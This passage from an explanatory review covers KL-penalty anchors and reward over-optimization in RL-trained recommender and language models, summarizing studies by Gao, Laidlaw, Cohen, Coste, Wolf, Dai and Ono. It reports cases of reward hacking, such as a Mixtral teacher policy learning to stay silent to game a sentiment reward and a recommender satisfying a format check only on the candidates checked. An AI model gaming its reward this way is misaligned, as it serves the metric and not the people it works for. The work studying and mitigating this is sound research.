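So far, K has applied to one recommendation. People scroll, and each video they see depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole session is a product of two kinds of factors, the probability of each recommendation given the history, and the probability of each reaction given the history and the video. If users react in the same way to the same history under both policies, the reaction factors cancel when one divides the session's probability under π by its probability under π₀. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

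KL(session) = sum over recommendations of the average KL(π ‖ π₀) at that point.

A KL divergence from the supervised policy of 0.05 nats per recommendation, averaged over the histories that the trained policy produces, adds up to 5 nats over 100 recommendations.

The ceiling from the start of this section also applies to whole sessions, with the session's budget in place of K. At 0.05 nats, an outcome of a single recommendation that has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference policy can reach at most about 2.3%. Over a session of 100 videos, that budget adds up to 5 nats. An outcome of the whole session that is equally rare under the reference policy, such as the user watching until four in the morning, could then reach 80%. Keeping that outcome below 3.7% would take an average budget of 0.001 nats per recommendation.

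Standard training doesn't account for this. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that many methods for language models treat each prompt as an independent one-step problem. A recommender that applies the same method to single requests from its logs measures only the divergence of 0.05 per request, not the accumulated 5. It also measures KL divergence on histories produced by an older system, which may differ from those its own recommendations lead to.

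### Similar recommendations, different states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a medical example of how small differences accumulate. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. Each decision looks almost the same as the reference policy's, but typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

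Similarly, suppose one kind of clip in a feed puts people off long videos for good, and the reference policy shows it in 1% of recommendations. A trained policy shows it in 2%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.004 nats per recommendation. After 100 recommendations, 63% of users have seen the clip under the reference policy and 87% under the trained one. If the probabilities are instead 0.01% and 0.02% and sessions last 10,000 recommendations, these percentages are almost the same, but the KL divergence per recommendation falls to 0.00004 nats.

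Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version. For any penalty based on the average divergence between the two policies' action distributions, KL or otherwise, and any scaling of that penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. As in the clip example, they make a harmful transition rarer per step and the horizon longer. Summing the divergence over the session instead of averaging it avoids this particular problem, because the sum doesn't vanish as sessions get longer.

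Their alternative is to measure the *occupancy* of each policy, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. In a feed, the state would include whatever matters about the user at that moment. The occupancy and the action measure are the same for a single recommendation. They are also the same for a language model writing one token at a time, because each text can arise in only one way. They can differ in a feed, because a user's reactions are partly random and many sequences of videos can leave someone equally tired or hooked.

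Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*. For two policies, it is

χ² = E_π[ π/π₀ − 1 ],

where π and π₀ now stand for occupancies. It charges for the ratio of the two probabilities, where KL divergence charges only for the logarithm of that ratio.

Their guarantee requires the proxy reward and the true reward to have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the theorem says

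true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. Once both rewards are standardized, the part of the proxy reward that the true reward doesn't explain has a variance of 1 − r², and applying the bound to this part gives the formula.

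If r = 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation, then a χ² of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 standard deviations. Once χ² exceeds 2.8, the bound is negative and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, the bound can't rise above zero even though a better policy exists. For a recommender, one could estimate r for engagement from logged reactions, but estimating it for users' welfare would require measuring welfare.

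The same inequality limits catastrophic Goodhart. If the error has a finite standard deviation under the reference policy, a finite χ² allows only a finite rise in the average error, even with a heavy tail. In the calculation with probabilities of 1/t³, raising the tail to 1/t gives a χ² of about t, so the policy with the smallest KL has the largest χ². A χ² of 1 also limits the probability of a one-in-1,000 outcome to 3.3% and of a one-in-a-million outcome to 0.1%, compared with 22% and 9.5% under 1 nat of KL.

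Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Occupancies can't be calculated exactly in the larger simulators, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and estimated the divergence from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

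| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Proxy reward, KL between actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward, KL between occupancies | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| Proxy reward, χ² between occupancies | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
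| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

An ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in all four tests, but it did no better than the reference policy in glucose control and only slightly better in the pandemic test. Penalizing occupancy improved on the reference policy in all four. In a fifth test, on a language model, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a smaller difference than the variation between KL runs.

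The numbers come from the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward. They report that the occupancy penalties and χ² worked over a wider range of strengths. However, a χ² occupancy penalty that counted only states and ignored actions did worse in traffic than the ordinary KL penalty.

A recommender team would struggle to use this method because the second network needs sessions from both policies, and RL against a frozen reward model generates candidate videos but no sessions. The team would have to collect sessions from live users or build a simulator of how users change.

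### A reference that is itself an imitation

Every ceiling above depends on the reference policy's probabilities. That policy is usually a model trained to imitate an older system or human editors, so even if a developer trusts them never to do something, the model might still do it. At Kuaishou, nobody can recover the probabilities of the cascade that OneRec learned to imitate.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to an imitation of a trusted system and still do things the trusted system never would. Suppose the trusted system never recommends gambling videos, and its imitator differs only in giving them a probability of 0.1%. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then only 0.001 nats. A policy trained with a limit of 1 nat on KL(policy ‖ imitator) can still recommend gambling videos 22% of the time, which makes KL(policy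 ‖ trusted) infinite. Supervised training keeps KL(trusted ‖ imitator) small but doesn't limit KL(policy ‖ trusted).

The paper's main theorem covers an idealized imitator that applies Bayes' rule over every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that could explain the demonstrator's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the imitator has to give the second one some weight. If it is Δ bits longer, a policy that follows it after the event has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator. This bound holds however long the policy acts afterwards. Since the event and the switch are usually simple to describe, Δ can be small.

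More training data helps very little. It rules out a switch at events that have already occurred, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

No real model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student, who was played by the unmodified Mixtral. The reward was a separate sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were. With a constant KL penalty, either the penalty failed to restrain the policy once it had found a good strategy, or the policy never began to learn. So they designed the policy so that it couldn't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

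The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because its silence made empty replies from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the natural continuation and added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

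A policy limited to 10 nats of KL divergence can make an outcome certain only if the outcome's original probability was at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on, so they conclude that the policy was further from the human data than from the imitator. They also found that longer conversations with the same total limit had at least as large a share of empty replies, despite a lower KL divergence per token. The evidence is limited to a handful of runs on one task, and they discarded one run for earning too little reward. The experiments also don't test their premise that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple.

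They don't blame KL divergence itself. If the limit is on the total shift in probability instead, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which considers every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give gambling videos 0.1%, 0.02% and 0, the imitator gives them 0. As long as an accurate model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the trusted policy, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

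The policy's probabilities no longer add up to 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues cannot test the method because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A recommender platform that still runs its old cascade could pass the uncertain requests to it. The new policy would then be as safe as the cascade against outcomes that the cascade never produces, but it would have no protection against the harmful recommendations that the cascade already makes.

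## Does the anchor limit drift or only slow it?

The ceilings in the previous section hold only while the policy stays within its KL budget, and none of the recommenders described so far enforces one. How far their policies drift depends mostly on whether the reference stays fixed.

### A fixed reference and a fixed penalty

A KL penalty limits drift if the reference policy, the reward model and the weight β stay fixed. Training then moves the policy toward an optimum, π*, that doesn't change however long training runs. π* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward model's score, and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

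If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of π* from the reference can't exceed 1/(8β²). To see this, let s = 1/β be the strength of optimization. As s grows from zero, the KL divergence grows at the rate s · Var(R), where Var(R) is the variance of the reward under π* at that strength. This variance is at most 1/4, so the KL divergence is at most s²/8. The bound is 3.1 nats at β = 0.2, but at β = 0.001 it is 125,000 nats, which is too large to be a useful limit.

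Even if the anchor keeps the policy within a finite distance of the supervised policy, that distance can still be too large. In the three-video catalogue, the reward model scored the cooking lesson 0.2, the football highlights 0.3 and the prank clip 0.7. Suppose their true values to the user are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
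| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.359 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.343 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

With β = 0.2, the policy stops drifting 0.61 nats from the reference policy, but it serves the user worse than the reference did. A developer who sees only the predicted reward can't tell, because it increases with each row of the table.

A developer who could measure the true reward might lower β until that reward starts to fall, and stop there. This works if the average true reward changes direction only once as β decreases. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem to that effect for best-of-n sampling and for policies of the form π*, but it is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose four kinds of video have predicted rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the reference policy's probabilities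 are proportional to 1, e⁻³, e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁷. When 1/β is 0, 6, 12 and 18, the average true reward under π* is 0.05, 0.91, 0.09 and 0.95, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once when the outputs are sorted by predicted reward. That seems a reasonable guess for many reward models, but it is an assumption about their errors.

### Stronger and weaker penalties

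In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, with the policy and reward model both fixed at 1.2 billion parameters. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off earlier. But when they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. The penalty determined how far along the curve a policy went but had no measurable effect on the curve's height. They describe the penalty's effect as equivalent to early stopping.

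The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given KL divergence, compared with runs without a penalty. This fits the mathematics, since π* has the highest predicted reward of all policies at a given KL divergence from the reference. A penalty therefore makes training gain more proxy reward for the same KL divergence, but nothing in the formula favours the gold score.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to lead to less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and say they don't know why.

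Even if the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it is useful for a recommender that trains continuously. Early stopping isn't an option when training never ends, but a penalty with a fixed reference can keep the policy close to that reference.

Later experiments fit this picture. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the gold-model setup with open models and reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a KL weight of 0.2 to remove the decline in gold score. That weight greatly reduced performance, evidently by stopping the policy well short of the best score it could have reached.

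*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several KL weights with a different kind of constraint, described below. The KL-penalized policies improved only near the starting point, while the other method's gold score was still rising at larger KL divergences. So the curve of gold score against KL divergence depends on the direction in which the policy moves, which the reward model determines under a KL penalty.

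### A reference that moves with the policy

The second version of OneRec is anchored by supervised training on the live stream of viewing sessions, not by a frozen reference policy. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes the model handling about a quarter of requests, and by then the stream presumably included sessions filled with OneRec's own recommendations. If so, the anchor was partly training the policy to imitate its own recent output.

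The extreme case is easy to solve. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, makes the result the new reference, and repeats this with the same reward model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so after k rounds

π_k(i) = π₀(i) · exp(k · R(i)/β) / Z.

A single round with β/k would have produced this policy. Twenty rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.05, so the rows of the table above also describe rounds 1, 2, 5 and 20 of a run with β = 1. Each of the first five rounds moves the policy only about 0.02 nats from the one before, but by the fifth it is 0.61 nats from the starting policy and the true reward has dropped below its original level. An anchor to the previous round therefore slows the drift but does not limit it. The first OneRec also took its reference from the previous round.

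A policy can drift far from its starting point even when each day's KL divergence is small, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Suppose a policy moves 0.01 nats a day, which is a step of length 0.1. If every step goes in the same direction, after 30 days the policy is at distance 3, or 9 nats, from its start. If the steps go in unrelated directions, their squares add up, and the total is only 0.3 nats. By the ceilings in the previous section, an outcome that had a probability of one in 1,000 can reach at most about 8.5% at 0.3 nats, but can become certain at 9 nats.

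RL against a fixed reward model should resemble the first case, since the model rewards the same things every day. When Gao and colleagues used no penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it would if every step went in the same direction. In a recommender, this growth eventually stops, because a policy that always shows the same video can't get any further from the reference.

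How much the anchor follows the policy depends on the policy's share of traffic. As a rough model, suppose the old cascade stays at position 0 and the policy is at distance x. If the policy fills a share f of the feed, the centre of the logs is at f · x. Supervised training pulls the policy back to that centre each day, and RL pushes it a step δ beyond. The distance then settles at

δ / (1 − f).

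At a share of 25%, the drift settles at 1.33 δ, hardly more than with a fixed anchor. At 90% it settles at 10 δ, with 100 times the KL divergence of a single step. At 100% it never settles. By this estimate, OneRec's anchor still limited drift fairly well at a quarter of traffic, because the cascade served the other three quarters. The model underestimates drift if the cascade's own ranking models also learn from the shared logs, since the cascade would then drift too.

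Freezing the reference avoids this, but Kuaishou's users upload new videos all the time and tastes change, so a frozen supervised policy gradually becomes a poor description of a sensible feed. A platform could instead keep a small group of users on the old system and train a fresh reference on their logs alone. That would probably hurt performance, judging by the A/B test in which a policy trained only on reactions to the cascade's recommendations did worse on app stay time and comments than one that also learned from its own. Measuring the policy's distance from a frozen snapshot is much easier. It doesn't restrain the policy, but it would reveal the 9 nats of drift that a day-to-day comparison measures as 0.01.

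### Do fresh logs repair the reward model?

The calculation with repeated rounds assumes that the reward model never changes. In practice, it is retrained on new logs, which contain users' reactions to what the policy has begun to promote. If training has doubled the share of prank clips and viewers skip them, the next reward model should score prank clips lower. RL would then push the policy in a new direction, and the daily steps would partly cancel.

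Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works for language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A policy with about 410 million parameters answered instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model judged pairs of its answers. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on those judgments, then used RL to train the policy against the proxy. The updated policy wrote the answers for the next round. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

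Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, measured over whole texts. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but only slightly after the third, and some over-optimization remained in every configuration. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again at high KL, which averages alone would not have shown.

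The result depended strongly on where each round started.

| Starting point of each round | What happened over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original supervised policy | Improved each round, with the least over-optimization |
| A mixture of the last round's starting and final weights | Improved steadily, but did not catch up and could not rescue the worst runs |
| The last round's final policy | Over-optimized again in round two; average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

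When each round started from the previous policy, the KL divergence from the supervised policy accumulated, as in the calculation above. The outputs also became less varied, so RL had little variety to learn from. The same scheme for sampling training data produced steady improvement when each round started from the supervised policy, so the failure came from the starting point. New feedback improved the reward model, but a policy that had already gone wrong was hard to correct.

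A recommender that trains on a live stream never returns to an earlier policy, so it resembles the last row of the table. The comparison is imperfect because OneRec's supervised training continues throughout, while Wolf and colleagues used only a very light KL penalty (weight 0.0001). They also found that training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than training it on the newest data alone, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, which they attribute to the larger training set. A reward model that learns mainly from the latest logs would miss that benefit.

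The cycle is also not guaranteed to settle down. Wolf and colleagues relate it to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. In those terms, a reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model changes the policy only slightly. RL generally violates this condition. Even a stable reward model could be a bad guide, because stability doesn't narrow the welfare gap.

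In a system like OneRec, the reward model and the supervised loss can also conflict, because both use the same logs. The reward model learns from viewers' reactions, while the supervised loss trains the policy to imitate the videos in longer sessions. If a viewer skips a prank clip in an otherwise long session, the skip could lower the clip's score while the clip still counts as an example to imitate. GenRec avoids this conflict by anchoring to clicks and orders.

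### Several reward models instead of one

Each retrained reward model still has errors that the policy can exploit until the next round. Another approach is to lower the score where it is likely to be wrong, which could raise the peak true reward instead of only changing how fast the policy reaches it.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random initial weights in the final layer and a different order of examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below subtracts half the variance, the setting that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

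| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | −1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.75 |

The mean favours B, while both cautious rules favour A because the models disagree about B.

With best-of-n sampling, up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were accurate and about 75% when a quarter of them were reversed. Neither cautious rule led to over-optimization, but taking the mean did on the noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without notably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight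 of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

An ensemble reveals errors through disagreement among its members, so it can miss errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both beat single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members had similar errors. Five reward models trained on Kuaishou's logs would presumably all overrate a misleading title that earned clicks. Wolf and colleagues found that combining the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using only the newest, at least with 70-million-parameter proxies. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the combinations came close to the best method by the fourth round.

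Eisenstein and colleagues also report that optimizing against one reward model often fails to raise the score from another trained on the same data. This suggests a simple check for recommender teams, who have no gold model. They could train two reward models on the same logs, optimize against one and track the other. If the second score stops rising while the first continues, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first. The check would miss errors that both models share.

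### Staying where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues argue that distance from the starting policy is the wrong thing to limit, because the region where a reward model is reliable may extend further from the supervised policy in some directions than in others. A KL penalty tight enough to keep the policy inside that region also keeps it out of distant parts where the reward model is still accurate.

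Dai and colleagues train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. A token is *supported* if the model gives it a positive probability. Neural networks almost never output exactly zero, so any implementation needs a cutoff. During RL, the method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves other values unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the policy improves at every step until it becomes the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

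They tested the premise by collecting responses during RL and pairing each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. When the RL response contained only supported tokens, the proxy and gold models ranked the pair the same way 75.91% of the time, about as often as on the proxy's test set. When it contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as ordinary RL went on.

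The main experiment used a policy of 7 billion parameters, a gold model of 8 billion, and proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. With the support constraint, the gold score rose throughout at all three proxy sizes and reached a higher level than with any of the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. Most of the alternatives over-optimized. One capped the proxy reward at a level where earlier runs had started to decline. This held the proxy score near the cap, but the gold score kept changing, so a steady proxy score doesn't mean the policy has stopped drifting.

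The support constraint should carry over to semantic IDs, since they are also tokens, but it does much less to prevent concentration. Moving a video from 0.1% to 100% of recommendations adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, but incurs no penalty under the support constraint if the video is in the logs. The narrowing that Li and colleagues measured, in which a recommender ended up ranking far fewer products first, could happen entirely within the supported region. Support also has to be defined for each user, because a video that is common in the logs may never have been shown to anyone with this person's history. If the logs come from a live stream, each clip that the policy shows becomes supported afterwards. Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate where it has data, so their method does not protect against errors inside that region.

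Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later compared both approaches with a method of their own, which suits recommenders because it modifies GRPO. They ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of a candidate's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. The answer is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

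where A is the candidate's score minus the group's mean score, h is the vector that the reward model's final layer receives for the candidate, and h̄ is the group's average vector. The update for each candidate then gets a weight of 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, a candidate with an advantage of 0.3 and a vector 1.5 away from the average has Δ = 0.2 and a weight of 0.5. If its vector is 6 away, Δ is 0.05 and the weight is −1, so training pushes the candidate in the opposite direction.

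In tests on summarization and instruction following with small open models, this method had the highest win rate according to the gold model in most settings, ahead of an uncertainty-weighted ensemble and the support constraint. Coste's ensembles beat single reward models, Dai's constraint beat the ensembles, and Ono's reweighting beat both, but each result comes from the method's own developers and uses a gold model in place of people. Ono's comparison is therefore not an independent replication of the earlier two results. Together, the results are good evidence that the height of the peak depends on how training treats doubtful scores, but weaker evidence about which treatment is best. None of these tests involved a recommender.

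### A supervised loss as pessimism

OneRec's anchor, supervised training alongside preference training, might also do more than slow the policy down. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from a deliberately pessimistic objective. The policy π should do well against the least favourable reward model r that still fits the preference data. Formally, one maximizes over π the minimum over r of

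η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + L(r),

where "base" is a baseline policy, L(r) is the loss of the reward model on the preference data, and η sets the degree of pessimism. If nobody has compared prank clips with anything, a reward model can give them any score without fitting the data worse. The minimum picks one that scores them low, so the policy gains nothing by promoting them.

This looks hard to compute, but it reduces to something familiar. If the set of reward models is convex, one can generally take the minimum and maximum in either order. For a given r, the best policy is then π*, and E_π*[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) equals β · ln Z. Writing r as β · ln(π*/π₀) + β · ln Z and subtracting its average under the baseline cancels ln Z and leaves

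β · (average of −ln π* over the baseline's outputs) + a constant.

That is the ordinary supervised loss. Since r is now a function of the policy, L(r) becomes the DPO loss. Minimizing the DPO loss plus a supervised loss with weight η · β is therefore the same as training against the least favourable plausible reward model.

The earlier example with two contradictory pairs shows the effect. The DPO loss is the same for a policy that splits its probability between the two known responses and one that gives 98% to the unseen response and 1% to each of the others. The supervised loss on the two known responses is 0.69 for the first policy and 4.6 for the second, so adding it favors the first.

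The first OneRec minimized a sum of exactly this form, with the logged sessions as the baseline's outputs. On this reading, its supervised loss both held the policy near old behaviour and discounted any reward that the preference pairs left undetermined. It did not protect against mistakes by the reward model that picked those pairs. The theorem fits the second OneRec less well, because its scores come from a separate P-Score model that the supervised loss can't change. That leaves no choice of reward model to be pessimistic about, so the loss is only the likelihood anchor described earlier, with a reference that partly follows the policy.

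## What have anchored recommenders shown in practice?

Several teams have switched an anchor off, varied its strength, or reported problems that arose with one in place. These studies all measure success by engagement, sales or correct prediction of the next item in a log, so their results are relevant to the prediction gap but can't show whether users were better off.

### The anchor with and without a corrected reward

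The cleanest comparison comes from JD's GenRec, where Zou and colleagues ran RL with and without each of its two safeguards, the relevance gate on the reward and the likelihood anchor on clicked and ordered products. They used about 560 million interaction sequences from one month and kept the last day for testing. HR@50 is the hit rate among 50 generated products, and the reward column is the reward model's score for the policy's top product.

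| Policy | HR@50 | Reward | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 0.7192 | 0.1027 | 4.96% |
| RL with gate | 0.7248 | 0.1177 | 6.03% |
| RL with gate and anchor | 0.7438 | 0.1212 | 2.68% |
| RL with neither | 0.6975 | 0.1045 | 1.75% |
| RL with anchor only | 0.7016 | 0.1067 | 1.96% |

Without the gate or the anchor, RL pushed HR@50 0.0217 below the supervised policy. Adding only the anchor recovered 0.0041 of that, about a fifth, while adding only the gate raised HR@50 slightly above the supervised policy. With the gate in place, the anchor raised HR@50 by a further 0.0190 and more than halved the share of invalid outputs. So the anchor stabilized training, but most of the protection came from correcting the reward. This fits how likelihood anchors work, since they penalize heavily for losing probability on products that users clicked and hardly at all for gaining probability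 on irrelevant ones.

Some of the anchor's gain may also come from the test's similarity to the anchor's training. The anchor trains the policy on clicked and ordered products, and HR@50 measures how well the policy predicts what users do next in the same logs. The published comparison has no run that continued supervised training on those products without RL, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.0190 depends on RL.

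Zou and colleagues call the ungated result a clear sign of reward hacking, in which the policy produces valid but irrelevant products. The low share of invalid outputs in the last two rows supports this explanation, but the reward scores fit it less well. Without the gate, the score for the top product rose only 2% to 4% above the supervised policy's, while the gated policies gained 15% and 18%. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model should score higher on it than a policy trained on a stricter version of the reward. The ungated runs look more like training that went badly on every count, perhaps because irrelevant products with middling scores made the comparison within each group less clear. The published score may also already include the gate, which would count irrelevant products as zero, but this is unclear from the paper.

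MiniOneRec has a KL penalty and starts from a supervised model, but it still over-optimized when Kong and colleagues replaced part of its reward with SASRec's scores. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in runs that apparently skipped supervised training, but the MiniOneRec result means that skipping it can't be the whole explanation.

JD also ran a month-long online test, with 10% of homepage traffic for each version. Compared with the existing pipeline, the supervised policy raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%, and the version with RL, gate and anchor raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Both versions' gains were statistically significant, but Zou and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two. The test also had no version with RL and no anchor, so we can't tell from it what the anchor contributed.

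*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a less favourable live result. Its first system combined GRPO with the same kind of likelihood anchor. In a 15-day online test, two measures of item page views rose by 0.09% and 0.14%, and the click-through rate fell by 0.09%. None of these changes was significant, although some offline reward scores had improved. The developers then restricted GRPO's updates to samples on which the reward model seemed reliable. In an eight-day test later the same month, the same three measures rose significantly, by 0.43%, 0.35% and 0.27%. The two tests ran in different weeks against different control groups, so they don't compare the versions directly. Still, as at JD, the larger gain came after a change in how training used the reward, with an anchor already in place.

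### When the anchor misses invalid outputs

Even with supervised training alongside RL, fewer than half of the sequences the second OneRec generated matched a real video. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to a *squeezing effect*, in which RL's negative updates leave some real videos no more probable than sequences that match no video.

This can happen with little change in the supervised loss. For example, 60 real videos might share 99% of the probability for one user, while 68 invalid sequences have 0.01% each. If every other real video has less than 0.01%, a search for the 128 most probable sequences returns more invalid ones than real ones. Yet the invalid sequences hold only 0.68% of the probability in total. If training shifted that much to them from all real videos, in proportion to each video's probability, the supervised loss would rise by less than 0.007 nats. The loss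 is an average over what users watched, while the share of valid outputs depends on the long tail of unlikely candidates.

The format reward restored validity, but how well it worked depended on which candidates the developers checked. When they checked the five most probable of 128 candidates, those five soon became 100% valid, but the validity of the full set rose and then fell, because the policy had learned to produce real videos only where the reward applied. Checking five random candidates instead raised validity steadily to 95%. The format reward also raised app stay time by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30% in online tests.

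The first version is a small case of over-optimization, even though its reward had no prediction errors. The check for a matching video is always right, but it covered only part of the output.

Tan and colleagues prevent their policy from generating nonexistent products by masking, during both training and use, every token that wouldn't lead to a real one.

### Viral clips

Many accounts on Kuaishou are what its developers call viral content farms, which mostly post repurposed and clipped videos of uneven quality. The *OneRec Technical Report* found that, without an output filter, OneRec showed users significantly more of these videos, which the developers feared would harm the platform.

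Anchoring to the logs evidently didn't prevent the rise. But the report doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the supervised policy, so RL may not have caused the rise.

The developers fixed this in the reward by multiplying viral clips' P-Scores by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever those clips exceed a target share of recommendations. This cut viral content's exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and app stay time held steady.

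The factor has to be quite small to have much effect, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If three candidates score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and the last is a viral clip, the clip's advantage is +1.4. Halving its score to 0.35 lowers the advantage only to +1.1, so training still promotes it more than the other two. A factor of 0.4 gives +0.5, and the advantage turns negative only when the factor is below about 0.36.

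This correction worked because the developers knew what they were looking for and could label it. Developers can use an anchor without such knowledge, which is its main attraction. But an anchor penalizes a rise in viral clips as much as any other shift of the same size.

### Gains from a step that no anchor covers

Kuaishou tested reward-model selection online for a week on 5% of traffic. The test also included a version of the second OneRec that showed users the policy's own choices.

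| Change against the cascade | Policy alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| App stay time, main app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| App stay time, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time, main app | +0.07% | +1.98% |
| Follows, main app | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments, main app | −1.56% | +5.27% |

On its own, the policy matched the cascade on time spent, within Kuaishou's 0.1% threshold, and did worse on follows and comments. A policy anchored to logs that came mostly from the cascade would probably behave much like the cascade. But the anchor may not be what made them similar, since a weak RL stage would give the same result.

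Nearly all of the improvement came from selection, which optimizes against the reward model at serving time. An anchor in training does not limit this optimization, which gets stronger as the policy generates more videos. In offline tests, the P-Score rose from 0.081 with 8 generated videos to 0.338 with 512. It reached 0.386 with 1,024, but the developers kept 512 to limit computation.

### How strong should the anchor be?

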